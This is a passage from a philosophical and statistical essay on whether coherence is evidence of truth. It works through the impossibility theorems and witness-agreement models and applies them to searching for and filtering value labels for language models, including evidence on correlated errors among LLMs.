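Olsson reached a similar conclusion by a different argument in his book *Against Coherence* (2005). He needs only two witnesses who make the same claim. In his model, nobody knows how reliable the witnesses are. Each has some probability of being reliable, which can change once they agree.

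The robbery from the previous section illustrates this, though the numbers here are not Olsson's. Suppose each witness either knows who did it and says so, or names one of the suspects at random. Both witnesses name Steve. In one version there are ten equally likely suspects, and in the other there are two.

| Chance that each witness knows | Probability that Steve did it, ten suspects | Probability that Steve did it, two suspects |
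|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

With ten suspects, two guessers would seldom pick the same name, so agreement is strong evidence. But Steve was less likely to be guilty at the start than with two suspects, and if the witnesses are probably guessing, their agreement doesn't make up for this. Shogenji's ratio is 10 with ten suspects and 2 with two, so it ranks the ten-suspect version higher, which is wrong when the witnesses are unlikely to know who is guilty. A measure that ranked the two-suspect version higher would be wrong when the witnesses have an even chance of knowing.

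Olsson's theorem applies to any measure that is "informative" about such agreeing witnesses, meaning that its score for them varies with the probabilities. The theorem doesn't apply to the simple overlap measure, which scores every case of complete agreement as 1. But because it gives all these cases the same score, that measure can't help anyone choose between the two versions.

The two theorems also hold different things fixed, as the Stanford Encyclopedia explains. Olsson fixes the initial probability that the witnesses are reliable but lets the prior probability of their claim vary, from 0.1 to 0.5 in the illustration. Bovens and Hartmann fix both the reliability of the sources and the prior probability that all the claims are true. Someone who thinks the prior should be the same in both cases being compared can therefore discount Olsson's proof, but still has to account for sets A and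 B.

Coherence may be better evidence that the witnesses are reliable than that their story is true. If each witness starts with a 0.5 chance of knowing who committed the crime, agreement raises that chance to 0.85 with ten suspects and to 0.60 with two. If the chance starts at 0.1, it rises to 0.17 and 0.11. In both cases, agreement is better evidence of knowledge with ten suspects than with two, even when it leaves Steve's guilt less probable. Olsson and Stefan Schubert showed in 2007 that some measures of coherence track reliability in a standard case of this kind, but Schubert later proved that no measure does so in general.

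### What should be equal

Most of the promising replies concern the phrase "other things being equal". Meijs and Douven surveyed several ways to avoid the conclusions of the two theorems in 2007. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes questioning what the proofs hold fixed as perhaps the least problematic way to challenge the premises, and names Douven and Meijs, Schupbach and Huemer among the philosophers who do so.

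Shogenji had taken this approach in 1999, before either theorem. He noticed that a few unrelated beliefs, such as that some rocks are heavier than others, are very likely to all be true, while the whole of medical science is highly coherent but almost certainly contains errors. He thought this comparison was unfair because the beliefs differ so much in how specific they are. He proposed comparing only sets with the same "total individual strength", the product of the probabilities of their members. That product is the denominator of his ratio, so if it is the same for two sets, the set with the higher ratio must have the higher joint probability.

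One of Olsson's two objections is that it makes no sense to hold individual strength fixed when testing Shogenji's ratio, because individual strength is part of the ratio. Olsson draws an analogy with medicine. A trial of a blood pressure drug should keep the patients' diets the same, but a trial of a whole way of life shouldn't, because diet is part of what it tests.

Huemer (2006), in *Against Coherence*, a review of Olsson's book, disputes the general rule behind this analogy, which is to hold fixed only what is independent of the thing being tested. His counterexample uses made-up quantities, where F = D + E and G = 2E + F. F seems to promote G, other things being equal. But if D rises from 2 to 4 while E falls from 2 to 1, F rises from 4 to 5 and G falls from 8 to 7. Olsson's rule forbids holding E fixed, because F depends on it, so the rule implies that F doesn't promote G. I think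 Huemer is right that this is the wrong verdict, and the analogy with diet therefore can't settle the matter.

Olsson's other, more serious objection is that Shogenji's argument concerns probabilities before the reports, and nothing follows about probabilities after them. Two sets of three interchangeable claims show this. In the first set, the prior probabilities of zero, one, two and three falsehoods are 0.25, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.30. In the second, they are 0.20, 0.10, 0.70 and 0. Every claim in both sets has a prior probability of 0.5, so the individual strengths are equal. Shogenji's ratio is higher for the first set (2.0, compared with 1.6 for the second), but at x = 0.1 the reports make the first set 89% likely to be entirely true and the second 92%.

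Huemer goes further in *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?* (2011). He would hold three things equal: the reliability of the sources, the joint probability of the claims, and the probability of each individual claim. He reasons that the prior probability of a single claim is not a matter of coherence, so it belongs among the "other things" to be held equal. Sets A and B do not meet this condition, because their claims have average priors of 0.47 and 0.50. Huemer concludes that the impossibility theorem can no longer be proved once the condition is added.

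For sets of three claims he is right. Under his conditions, the denominators for two sets differ only by the difference in a_1 multiplied by x(1 − x)², which is never negative. The set with the lower a_1 is more probable at every level of reliability, just as it was for pairs when only a_0 was equal. (Shogenji's ratio can't take advantage of this, because fixing the joint and individual probabilities fixes the ratio too.)

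But the problem comes back with four claims. Consider two more sets of interchangeable claims:

| | None false | One false | Two false | Three false | Four false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set C | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Set D | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0 |

C and D both have a joint probability of 0.2, and every individual claim has a prior of 0.5. C is more probable at x = 0.1 (0.934 to 0.924), but D is more probable at x = 0.5 (0.542 to 0.533). So Bovens and Hartmann's argument still applies when Huemer's condition is met. If the probability of every pair of claims were also held equal, the same problem would arise in sets of five, and each further condition of this kind would move it to larger sets. For a set of several hundred labels, nearly everything would have to be held equal before a ranking by coherence was safe.

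The Stanford Encyclopedia also warns that the more one holds fixed, the easier it is for a measure of coherence to be truth-conducive, until the claim that it is truth-conducive becomes true by definition.

### The other premises

Another response is to reject the assumption that the sources are independent given the facts. In *Weak bayesian coherentism* (2007), Huemer derives a general condition under which two agreeing sources can support a claim even if neither supports it alone. Roughly, given that one source has made the claim, the other must be more likely to agree if the claim is true than if it is false.

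How much Huemer's condition helps depends on the theorem. Poston (2021), in *Coherence & Confirmation*, notes that the name "impossibility theorems" covers earlier results by Huemer and Olsson as well as the two proofs above. The earlier results concern sources that have no individual credibility, and Huemer's condition answers those. It does much less against sets A and B, which remain counterexamples because independent sources that are better than chance also satisfy the condition. A defender of coherence would have to exclude independent sources altogether, even though these were supposed to be the favourable case.

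Huemer also rejects the assumption that coherence depends only on what the reports say. Agreement is impressive when three witnesses separately tell the same improbable story, but one witness who tells it three times adds nothing by repeating it. The contents are the same in both cases, so coherence must depend partly on where the reports come from. This seems a fair point about the ordinary use of the word. But A and B each have three separate, equally good sources, so counting sources doesn't distinguish them. To get both comparisons right, a measure would have to take the reliability of the sources into account, which would make it close to a calculation of the posterior probability, the probability after the reports. The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that coherence would then no longer be a property of what people report, which was the original idea.

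In his review, Huemer adds that some coherence may consist in one claim explaining another, as the twin explains the alibi, and that probabilities might not capture this. This leaves open the possibility of a different theory of coherence, but it doesn't support any of the numerical measures that developers now use.

Bovens and Hartmann themselves would give up the assumption that any two sets can be ranked. If the symptoms in one set all point to a single disease and those in another rarely occur together, the first set is plainly more coherent. But when sets contain both supporting and conflicting relations, it may make no sense to say which is more coherent. On this view, A and B can't be ranked. That is a reasonable position for a philosopher, but it is harder to apply to a search algorithm such as ICM, which works by comparing scores.

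### Weaker links with truth

Coherence could still be useful if it usually went with truth. Staffan Angere ran computer simulations in 2007 and 2008 and found that, for almost all the established measures, higher coherence usually came with higher probability. William Roche proved the weaker result that assuming a set is coherent always raises the probability of each of its members, though the increase may be small.

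*Why Coherence Matters* reports simulations that test whether coherence can distinguish true sets from false ones. Each run created a random probability distribution over possible worlds, picked one world as the actual one, and generated a set of two to seven claims. The set counted as true only if every claim was true in the actual world. All four overlap-based measures in the study identified the true sets better than chance, even though the simulations kept the prior joint probability constant within each comparison.

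In Hartmann and Trpin's simulations, each claim had to come with a true piece of evidence that made it more probable. They imposed this restriction because a fairy tale can be perfectly coherent without having anything to do with reality. The simulations therefore support coherence as a rough guide for claims that already have some connection to the facts, but they don't show that coherence can supply that connection.

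In *Why does coherence appear truth-conducive?*, Shogenji considers a simple model in which the probability of a hypothesis given the evidence depends only on the hypothesis's prior probability and how each piece of evidence relates to it. Once these are known, the coherence of the evidence adds nothing.

### Two batches of value labels

The theorems apply most directly to filtering, where people have supplied the labels. Suppose A and B are two batches of three labels for the Republican persona, each label from a different annotator, and a developer wants to keep the better batch. A label is now false if it doesn't match the majority answer among Republicans. Batch B is more likely to contain no false labels if the annotators know Republicans well, and batch A is if they are mostly guessing. The developer can't tell which is the case from how the labels fit together, so they have to estimate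 x another way, most obviously by asking some Republicans and comparing their answers with the labels.

Developers might not care whether a batch is flawless and might instead prefer the one with the larger share of correct labels. This standard is in the spirit of Merricks's proposal to judge beliefs individually, but which batch is better again depends on x. At x = 0.2, the average label is 89.7% likely to be correct in batch A and 89.5% in batch B. At x = 0.8, the figures are 55.8% and 56.5%. In both cases, the batch that is more likely to be flawless has the lower expected share of correct labels. No ranking of the batches by coherence is right for all annotators on either standard.

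Generating a set is different because there are no annotator reports to update on. If the model's probabilities accurately described the group, the set most likely to be entirely correct would be the one with the highest joint probability. Another set can score higher on mutual predictability, because that measure ignores every case with more than one wrong label. Whether a generated set is correct depends mostly on how accurate the model's probabilities are, which the impossibility theorems don't cover.

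Filtering has another risk, which the theorems leave out because they assume that sources make their mistakes independently. In *Coherence as a Constraint on Scientific Inquiry*, Trpin and Justin simulated agents who try to learn the probabilities in a small network of events, such as whether it rains and whether the grass is wet. Some agents accepted all the evidence they gathered, while others rejected any evidence that would make their beliefs less coherent. The agents who filtered ended up with more accurate beliefs when much of the evidence was wrong at random, but filtering led them away from the truth when there was little noise or when the errors were all biased in the same direction.

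Trpin and Justin give a historical example of each outcome. In 2011, physicists doubted a measurement of neutrinos travelling faster than light because it clashed with relativity, and a faulty cable turned out to be responsible. Robert Millikan's 1913 value for the electron's charge was slightly wrong, and later experimenters discounted better measurements because they disagreed with his. Both outcomes are possible with value labels. If annotators mislabel a few cases through carelessness, a coherence filter will probably remove some of the mistakes. But if most of them share the same wrong picture of Republicans, the labels that don't fit will include the correct ones.

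## Conditions under which coherence is evidence

Agreement between witnesses is often excellent evidence, even though the impossibility theorems rule out a general ranking of sets by coherence. C. I. Lewis explained in 1946 why it can be, using the example of "relatively unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). No single witness makes the story believable. But witnesses who were only guessing would seldom agree, as in the robbery with ten suspects, so the most likely explanation of their agreement is that the story is true. Lewis compared a chance agreement to drawing the only white marble from a huge number several times in a row.

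His description contains two conditions. The witnesses are only *relatively* unreliable, so each report is some evidence by itself, and they tell the story *independently*. A language model's labels may well meet the first condition, but they are hardly independent, and searching for coherent labels makes them less so.

### What each witness adds

Suppose several people label as True or False the claim that most Republicans would answer "basically different" to Pew's parenting question. Before anyone answers, the two labels are equally likely to be correct, and each person has a 60% chance of being right whichever one is. Their answers are also conditionally independent, meaning that someone who already knew the correct label could not predict one person's answer any better by learning another's.

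The probabilities then multiply. The chance that n people all answer True is 0.6^n if the claim is true and 0.4^n if it is false. By Bayes' theorem,

P(claim is true | n people answer True) = 0.6^n / (0.6^n + 0.4^n)

The probability is 0.60 after one answer, 0.69 after two matching answers, 0.77 after three, 0.88 after five and 0.98 after ten. Each answer multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. A witness has individual credibility if this ratio is above 1, meaning that the witness's report alone makes the claim more probable.

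For people who are right only 50% of the time, the ratio is 1. Matching answers from them leave the probability at 0.5, however many there are, because multiplying the odds by 1 doesn't change the odds. Huemer proved this in 1997 for two witnesses who make the same claim.

Olsson extended the proof to witnesses who make different claims that fit together, which is closer to the case of value examples. Suppose Helen says that Robert, a robbery suspect, has a gun, and Peter says that Robert is a professional criminal. If each witness would be just as likely to make their claim whether or not it was true, their two statements are equally probable under every combination of the facts. Hearing both therefore doesn't change the probability of either claim, however well the claims fit together.

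When annotators are more accurate than chance, a label on a related question can help nearly as much as a second label on the same question. Suppose there are two questions, one of them about parenting. A group gives the conservative answer to both with probability 0.45, to neither with probability 0.45, and to only one with probability 0.05 for each question. An annotator who is right 60% of the time reports a conservative answer to the parenting question, which raises the probability of that answer from 0.5 to 0.6. If a second annotator of the same accuracy then reports a conservative answer to the other question, the probability for the parenting question rises to 0.67, compared with 0.69 if the second annotator had confirmed the parenting label directly. If both annotators were guessing, it would stay at 0.5.

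Conditional independence requires more than annotators not talking to each other. On Olsson's definition, Helen's statement may depend directly only on whether Robert has a gun, not on whether he is a criminal. An annotator labelling the parenting item must likewise respond only to what Republicans think about parenting. Someone who works alone but fills in each answer from a general impression that Republicans are conservative doesn't meet this condition.

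### BonJour's objection

The philosopher Laurence BonJour thought Lewis had conceded too much. In a 1985 book, he argued that if enough independent witnesses agree, the only available explanation is that they are telling the truth, even if none of them had any credibility to begin with. The proofs show that he was wrong if the witnesses' reports are conditionally independent, and the Stanford Encyclopedia notes that he gradually retreated from his position.

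A witness can be wrong most of the time and still have individual credibility, which makes his view tempting. Suppose there are ten equally likely suspects, and each witness names the culprit 20% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other nine at random. Such a witness seems useless but is right twice as often as chance. The probability that Steve did it is 36% if two such witnesses name him and 74% if four do.

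Witnesses of this kind cannot exist for True/False labels, because a random guess is right 50% of the time and two people who both get a label wrong must give the same wrong answer. The number of possible wrong answers also matters in the discussion of voting among AI agents in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026). On open-ended reasoning problems, wrong answers can be spread over many values while right answers are all the same, so the right answer may win the vote even if most agents are wrong and their errors are correlated.

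Huemer later withdrew his objection to BonJour when he replaced conditional independence with the weaker condition described in the previous section. A contrived case shows how agreement can be evidence under that condition. When a claim is true, two witnesses either both assert it or both stay silent, with equal chances. When it is false, exactly one of them asserts it, and either is equally likely to be the one. Each witness therefore asserts the claim half the time whether or not it is true, so one assertion alone is no evidence for the claim, but two together prove it.

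If both witnesses stayed silent, that would also prove the claim, and in *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?* Huemer assumes that defenders of coherence wouldn't want this result. He avoids it by redefining a witness who lacks credibility as one whose assertion makes no difference when the other witness doesn't assert the same thing. A developer would still need a reason to think a particular group of labellers meets Huemer's weaker condition. If the labellers share a stereotype, falsehoods that fit it may produce agreement more readily than truths.

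### Too much agreement

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that something makes all the labellers give the same answer, such as a stereotype they all picked up from the same news coverage. The shared answer is as likely to be wrong as right. Otherwise the labellers are independent and 60% accurate, as before. The chance that n of them all answer True is 0.9 × 0.6^n + 0.05 if the claim is true, and 0.9 × 0.4^n + 0.05 if it is false.

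| People who all answer True | Probability of the claim, no shared bias | Probability of the claim, 10% chance of shared bias | Probability that the bias was at work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.95 |

Confidence peaks at four people and then falls towards 0.5, because independent labellers of this quality seldom all agree. Five of them all answer True only about 4% of the time, but the shared bias, when it operates, makes all five answer True half the time. A longer run of agreement is therefore more likely to come from the bias.

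A single dissenter would rule out the bias. If four of five people answer True, the probability of the claim is 0.77, compared with 0.67 if all five do. With ten people, the probability is 0.96 if nine answer True and 0.53 if all ten do.

*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) works through the same effect in police identity parades. Based on earlier experiments, it assumes that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. It also assumes that 1% of parades are so badly run that 90% of witnesses choose the suspect, guilty or not. If guilt and innocence are equally likely at the start, no number of unanimous witnesses can then make guilt 95% certain. Even if only one parade in 10,000 is biased, confidence peaks at five witnesses and is lower with ten than with three. The paper connects this to a rule in the Talmud,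 under which the Sanhedrin, an ancient Jewish court, acquitted a defendant whom all its judges had voted to condemn.

Confidence falls to 0.5 only because the bias is assumed to give the right answer half the time. If the shared answer were right 70% of the time, confidence would peak at 0.78 with five people and then settle at 0.70. A large, unanimous crowd would then be as reliable as the source its members share. For labels from a language model, that source is whatever the model learned in pretraining. The section on coherence as fit with a pretrained model covers how reliable that is.

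### The same agreement from different causes

In *Coherence and Confirmation Through Causation*, Gregory Wheeler and Richard Scheines explain the point about independence in terms of causes. They begin with two witnesses who give matching, detailed accounts of how Mrs White killed her employer, Dr Black. The police then learn that one witness was nowhere near the scene and had repeated what the other told her to say. The agreement between the accounts is then no longer evidence that Mrs White killed him, although they match as closely as before.

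No measure of agreement could distinguish two independent labellers from a pair in which one sometimes copies the other. Two independent labellers, each 60% accurate, both answer True 26% of the time. If they answered at random, they would both do so 25% of the time, so Shogenji's ratio for the two answers is 1.04. If one labeller is replaced by a person who copies the other 4% of the time and otherwise tosses a coin, both still answer True 26% of the time, and the ratio is still 1.04. But two True answers from the independent pair make the claim 69% likely, while two from the labeller and the copier leave it at 60%, because the copier's answer depends only on the labeller's answer and a coin.

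Wheeler and Scheines draw such situations as graphs, with an arrow from each cause to its effects. If the witnesses are independent, an arrow runs from the facts to each report, whereas with hearsay an arrow runs from the facts to one report and another from that report to the second. Their larger version of the murder case includes a windfall that Dr Black received before his death, which bears on Mrs White's guilt, and a newspaper report that he was rich. The newspaper report fits the windfall well, but it adds nothing to the case against her for anyone who already knows about the windfall. Testimony from a Miss Scarlett that White did it would add to the case, however weak a witness she was.

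Evidence can also be strong without being coherent. White's recent bankruptcy has no connection with Black's windfall, but each fact counts against her, and in a wide range of cases the two together support her guilt more than a coherent pair does. Coherence is a good guide to the strength of evidence in one arrangement, where the hypothesis is the only thing connecting the pieces of evidence. In that arrangement, if the reports being compared are equally common, a stronger correlation between them means more support for the hypothesis.

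ICM's labels are far from that arrangement. The model chooses each label in light of the others, so the labels influence one another, and the model's training influences all of them. This is like questioning one witness hundreds of times while reading her earlier answers back to her. The facts about the group affect the labels only through the text in the model's training.

### How much language models' errors overlap

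A developer could try to get more independent sources by sampling the same model repeatedly or by asking several different models. Recent measurements suggest that repeated sampling hardly helps and that using different models helps somewhat.

In Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, 15 models with downloadable weights estimated quantities that nobody could simply look up, in teams of up to 30 copies of one model. Across questions, the errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906. A standard formula converts N answers whose errors have a correlation of ρ into an equivalent number of independent ones:

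N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Thirty answers from one model were therefore worth about 1.1 independent answers. For the median model, averaging them gave an error 1.7% lower than that of a single answer.

The copies did not influence one another in this part of the experiment. On each question, their answers scattered randomly around the model's typical answer. Averaging removed the scatter but not the difference between the typical answer and the truth, which all the copies shared. More sampling therefore shows more precisely what a model tends to answer, but not whether that answer is right.

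*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) studied approve-or-reject decisions, which are closer to True/False labels. It collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on factual claims, mathematical solutions, computer programs and answers to TruthfulQA questions. Errors in repeated samples from the same model had a median correlation of 1.00 and a mean of 0.84, and taking the majority vote of three samples made almost no difference.

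Li and Hai found average correlations of about 0.58 to 0.60 between open-weight models from different families, and Fortuna and Bertalanič found 0.59 between different models. At that level, 30 answers from different models provide about as much evidence as 1.7 independent answers. Li and Hai also derive a limit on the accuracy of majority voting. With a correlation of 0.6 on their measure and members who are each right 80% of the time, even an infinitely large committee would be right only 86% of the time. If the members were independent, the committee's accuracy would approach 100% as it grew.

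More accurate models don't seem to make more independent errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 349 on another. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time in the first comparison, where chance would give 33%, and 42% of the time in the second, where chance would give 13%. Errors overlapped more between models from the same company, but also between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés suited job descriptions, a matter of judgement that is perhaps more like labelling values. For a typical pair of models from different companies, the differences from human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65.

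Shared errors can make a majority vote less accurate than the best single voter. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. The effect was milder in *SLMJury* (2026), where the best panel of three model judges beat the best single judge by 0.06 percentage points.

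The overlap is sometimes smaller. In *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026), pairs of models agreed on a wrong answer only 10 to 12 percentage points more often than chance would predict, and models with the same pretraining lineage overlapped no more than others. Accounting for shared errors when combining the models' answers didn't help. The correlation evidently varies with the models and the task, so a developer would have to measure it for the task at hand.

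Some of the overlap in errors may come from the questions rather than the models. Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged 5.5% of the answers in their key as possible mistakes, though removing them changed little. None of these studies measured errors about what a group values. Those errors could easily overlap more, since different models learn about Republicans or Brazilians from much the same text and would pick up the same stereotypes. If several base models agree on a persona's labels, it seems safer to count their agreement as one or two independent pieces of evidence than as several.

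### Searching for agreement

Answers can be brought into agreement without becoming more accurate. Fortuna and Bertalanič also let the copies in each team read each other's answers and revise their own over three rounds. The spread of answers within teams shrank by 93%, while the copies' shared error changed by about 1%.

In a passage that Olsson quotes, Lewis called it absurd to suppose that unreliable reporters would serve the truth if they "got together and fudged their stories into agreement". A search for the most coherent labels does something similar, because it changes the labels that don't fit until they agree with the rest.

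A high coherence score is evidence that a model's picture of a group is accurate only if the score would probably have been lower had the picture been inaccurate. Suppose someone draws up a set of labels from that picture without checking how well they cohere, and that such a set scores high 50% of the time if the picture is accurate and 5% of the time if it isn't. If the picture was equally likely to be accurate or inaccurate beforehand, a high score makes it 91% likely to be accurate.

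Now suppose a search generates 100 such sets independently and returns the one with the highest score. At least one set is practically certain to score high if the picture is accurate, but the chance is still 99.4% if the picture is wrong. A high score therefore raises the probability that the picture is accurate from 50% to only 50.1%. ICM considers far more than 100 labellings, and it moves towards higher scores instead of trying labellings at random. Running it from several starting points and keeping the best result, as Mahbub and colleagues do, improves the search but makes a high score even less surprising.

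The labels may still be the model's best guess about the group, and if the model knows the group well, that guess will be good. But the reason to trust them is then the model's knowledge, and the score adds no further evidence. A developer who trusts the labels because the model is knowledgeable, and then trusts them more because they scored well, is counting the same evidence twice.

A developer could restore some of the score's value by running the same search for an invented group, about which the model has no information, or with the group's name removed from the prompt. If the resulting labels score as high as those for real Republicans, the score is uninformative. If they score much lower, the model has at least learned a definite picture of Republicans, though it may be a caricature. New answers from real Republicans are a better test because the search could not have fitted its labels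 to them.

### Slips and exceptions

Coherence is better evidence when it is used to filter labels, because people supplied the labels before anyone measured coherence. If the annotators know the group, each label is credible on its own, and there is reason to suspect a mistake in a label that clashes with the others. That label might also reflect a real exception in what the group values.

In a hypothetical survey of 100 questions, the group's majority gives the answer that its general outlook would suggest on 90 questions, but not on the other 10. Annotators label all 100 and mislabel a random 10%. A coherence filter then removes every label that departs from the general pattern.

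| | Labels that fit the pattern (kept) | Labels that don't fit (dropped) |
|---|---|---|
| 90 typical questions | 81 correct | 9 wrong |
| 10 exceptional questions | 1 wrong | 9 correct |

The filter raises the accuracy of the remaining labels from 90% to 99%, but half of the labels it dropped were correct. Those were the only correct labels for questions where the group departs from its own pattern, and the one such question left in the set has the wrong label. A model that learned from the filtered set would probably apply the pattern everywhere and be right on 90 of the 100 questions, no better than the original labels. If the annotators had mislabeled only 2% of the questions, about 10 of the 12 dropped labels would have been correct.

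In this simple model, the dropped labels include more slips than genuine exceptions exactly when annotators slip more often than the group departs from the pattern. The coherence score measures neither rate. Filtering is sensible when annotators are careless and the group has uniform views, but it mostly deletes genuine exceptions when annotators are careful and the group's views often depart from the pattern. It also removes the most examples from people whose values fit the expected pattern least well.

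A developer can send the labels that don't fit to a second annotator instead of deleting them. In the example with 10% slips, a label that doesn't fit is equally likely to be a slip or a real exception. If an independent annotator of the same quality gives the same label, the chance that it is a real exception rises to 90%. The developer then uses low coherence only to choose which labels to check, and relies on people who know the group to judge which are correct.

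### Making probabilities coherent

One theorem guarantees that a particular way of making a set of judgements more coherent brings them closer to the truth. It applies to probabilities rather than True/False labels, and coherence here means only that the probabilities obey the laws of probability. Bruno de Finetti proved the original version, published in 1974, and Predd, Osherson and colleagues generalized it in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (2007).

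The theorem uses a penalty to score probabilities. Under the simplest rule, each claim counts as 1 if true and 0 if false, and the penalty is the sum of the squared differences between these numbers and the claims' probabilities. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.7 to the claim that most Republicans would answer "basically different" and 0.5 to the claim that they would not. The nearest coherent pair is 0.6 and 0.4.

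| Probabilities for the claim and its negation | Penalty if the claim is true | Penalty if the claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.5 (incoherent) | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 (nearest coherent pair) | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 (also coherent) | 0.02 | 1.62 |
| 0.2 and 0.8 (also coherent) | 1.28 | 0.08 |

Moving to the nearest coherent pair lowers the penalty by 0.02 whether the claim is true or false, so the developer gains without knowing which it is. If each pair of probabilities is a point on a plane, the coherent pairs lie on the straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1), whose ends represent the two possible truths. The shortest route from (0.7, 0.5) to the line meets it at a right angle. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from (0.7, 0.5) to either end is therefore the squared distance to the meeting point plus the squared distance from there to that end. Moving onto the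 line at that point removes the first part, which is 0.1² + 0.1², or 0.02.

With more claims, the line becomes a solid shape with the possible truths at its corners, and moving to the nearest point of the shape lowers the penalty by at least the squared distance moved. Predd and colleagues prove that for every incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set gets a lower penalty whatever the truth is, and that no coherent set can be beaten in this way. Their result covers any continuous "proper" scoring rule, meaning one under which forecasters expect the lowest penalty if they announce the probabilities they really hold. Rules other than squared error measure distance differently, so the nearest coherent point may differ. *Dominating countably many forecasts* (2014) explains that de Finetti had earlier used the squared-error version as one of two definitions of coherence. The other required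 that a person's probabilities not commit them to a set of bets that is sure to lose. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) deals with how far such results extend.

The guarantee doesn't cover other coherent points. The pair 0.9 and 0.1 is coherent, but it does far worse than the original 0.7 and 0.5 if the claim is false. A coherent pair beats the original whether the claim is true or false only if its first number lies between about 0.588 and 0.608. A badly mistaken model can also remain inaccurate after its probabilities are made coherent. If the claim is false, moving from 0.95 and 0.15 to 0.9 and 0.1 lowers the penalty only from 1.625 to 1.62.

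The guarantee therefore doesn't cover ICM's repair of contradictions. Labelling both a claim and its negation True gives each a probability of 1, with a penalty of 1 whatever the facts are. The nearest coherent point gives each a probability of 0.5, with a penalty of 0.5. But ICM has to label one True and the other False, so the penalty is 0 if it chooses correctly and 2 if it doesn't. On average, this beats leaving the contradiction alone only if the choice is right more than half the time, and it beats assigning 0.5 to each only if the choice is right more than three quarters of the time. How often the choice is right again depends on individual credibility.

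The theorem also assumes that the constraint is certain to hold. A claim and its negation can't both be true, but a group can depart from its usual pattern. Suppose a developer assumes that a group must give either the conservative answer to two questions or the liberal answer to both. A model gives the conservative answers probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the developer moves them to the nearest equal pair, 0.5 and 0.5. If the group is conservative on the first question and liberal on the second, this change raises the penalty from 0.08 to 0.5.

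## Coherence as fit with a pretrained model

Searching for coherent labels adds no evidence of its own, but it could still be a good way to draw out what a model has learned. Qiu and colleagues give the most developed theory of why it might work. They measure coherence by joint log-probability and prove that a coherent set is safer to generalise from once somebody has checked part of it. They also prove that this guarantee is best when the prior is close to whatever produced the true answers, and they recommend a pretrained model as the prior. ICM and similar methods involve no such check, and for them Qiu and colleagues offer only a conjecture.

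### Labels as a message

Suppose a developer wants to send a colleague True/False labels for 180 survey items, and both have the same language model. At one bit per label, the message takes 180 bits. They can shorten it by using short codes for labels the model gives high probability and longer codes for the rest. An ideal code uses −log₂ p bits for a label the model gives probability p. If the model gives each label a probability of 0.9 given the earlier ones, the message takes about 27 bits.

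This total, the joint log-probability without its minus sign, is the description length of the set. In this example, each label that follows a pattern the model can pick up takes only 0.15 bits, while an exception that the model gives a probability of 0.1 takes 3.3 bits.

### Checking some of the labels

Now suppose the developer picks N items at random, finds out the true answers and counts how many labels are right. Let L be the description length of the whole set, and δ the risk of an unrepresentative sample that the developer is willing to run. Qiu and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, this holds for every possible set of labels at once:

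|accuracy on the checked items − accuracy on all items| ≤ √((2L + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N)

With 1,000 checked answers and a 5% risk, the two logarithms on the right add up to 5.8. The gap is then at most 0.32 for a set that takes 100 bits (the square root of 205.8/2,000) and at most 0.63 for one that takes 400.

Short descriptions help because there are few of them. A developer who tries many sets and keeps the one that does best on the checked items may simply have found a lucky one. No more than 2^100 sets can take 100 bits or fewer, compared with 2^400 for 400 bits, so there are fewer chances of a fluke. (The bound is also looser than it has to be. If one divides the 5% risk among the sets in proportion to their probabilities, a standard inequality gives 0.19 and 0.37 for the same two cases.)

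Coherence makes the result of a check, good or bad, carry over to the unchecked labels, but it doesn't make the labels likely to be correct. If only 10% of the checked labels in the 100-bit set are right, the theorem guarantees that no more than 42% of all its labels are. The theorem holds whatever model supplies the probabilities, even one trained only on fairy tales, as long as the developer fixes the model before the check.

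Even this matters only when the developer uses the checked answers to choose the labels. If a search such as ICM has already produced one set of labels without using those answers, ordinary sampling theory limits the gap to about 0.04 for 1,000 checks at the same 5% risk, however coherent the labels are.

### Why the prior should be a pretrained model

Choosing labels only by their score on the checked answers invites overfitting: a set can match all 1,000 of them and be arbitrary everywhere else. The usual remedy is regularisation, a penalty on complicated choices. Qiu and colleagues use the right-hand side of the bound as the penalty and pick the set with the highest checked accuracy after subtracting it. If the true labels take L* bits, the accuracy of the chosen set is, with probability 1 − δ, at least

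1 − √((4L* + 2 log₂ e + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / N)

With the same 1,000 answers and 5% risk, this guarantees 70% accuracy if the true labels take 20 bits to describe and 36% if they take 100. At 400 bits the formula falls below zero, so it gives no guarantee. A good prior therefore gives the true labels a short description.

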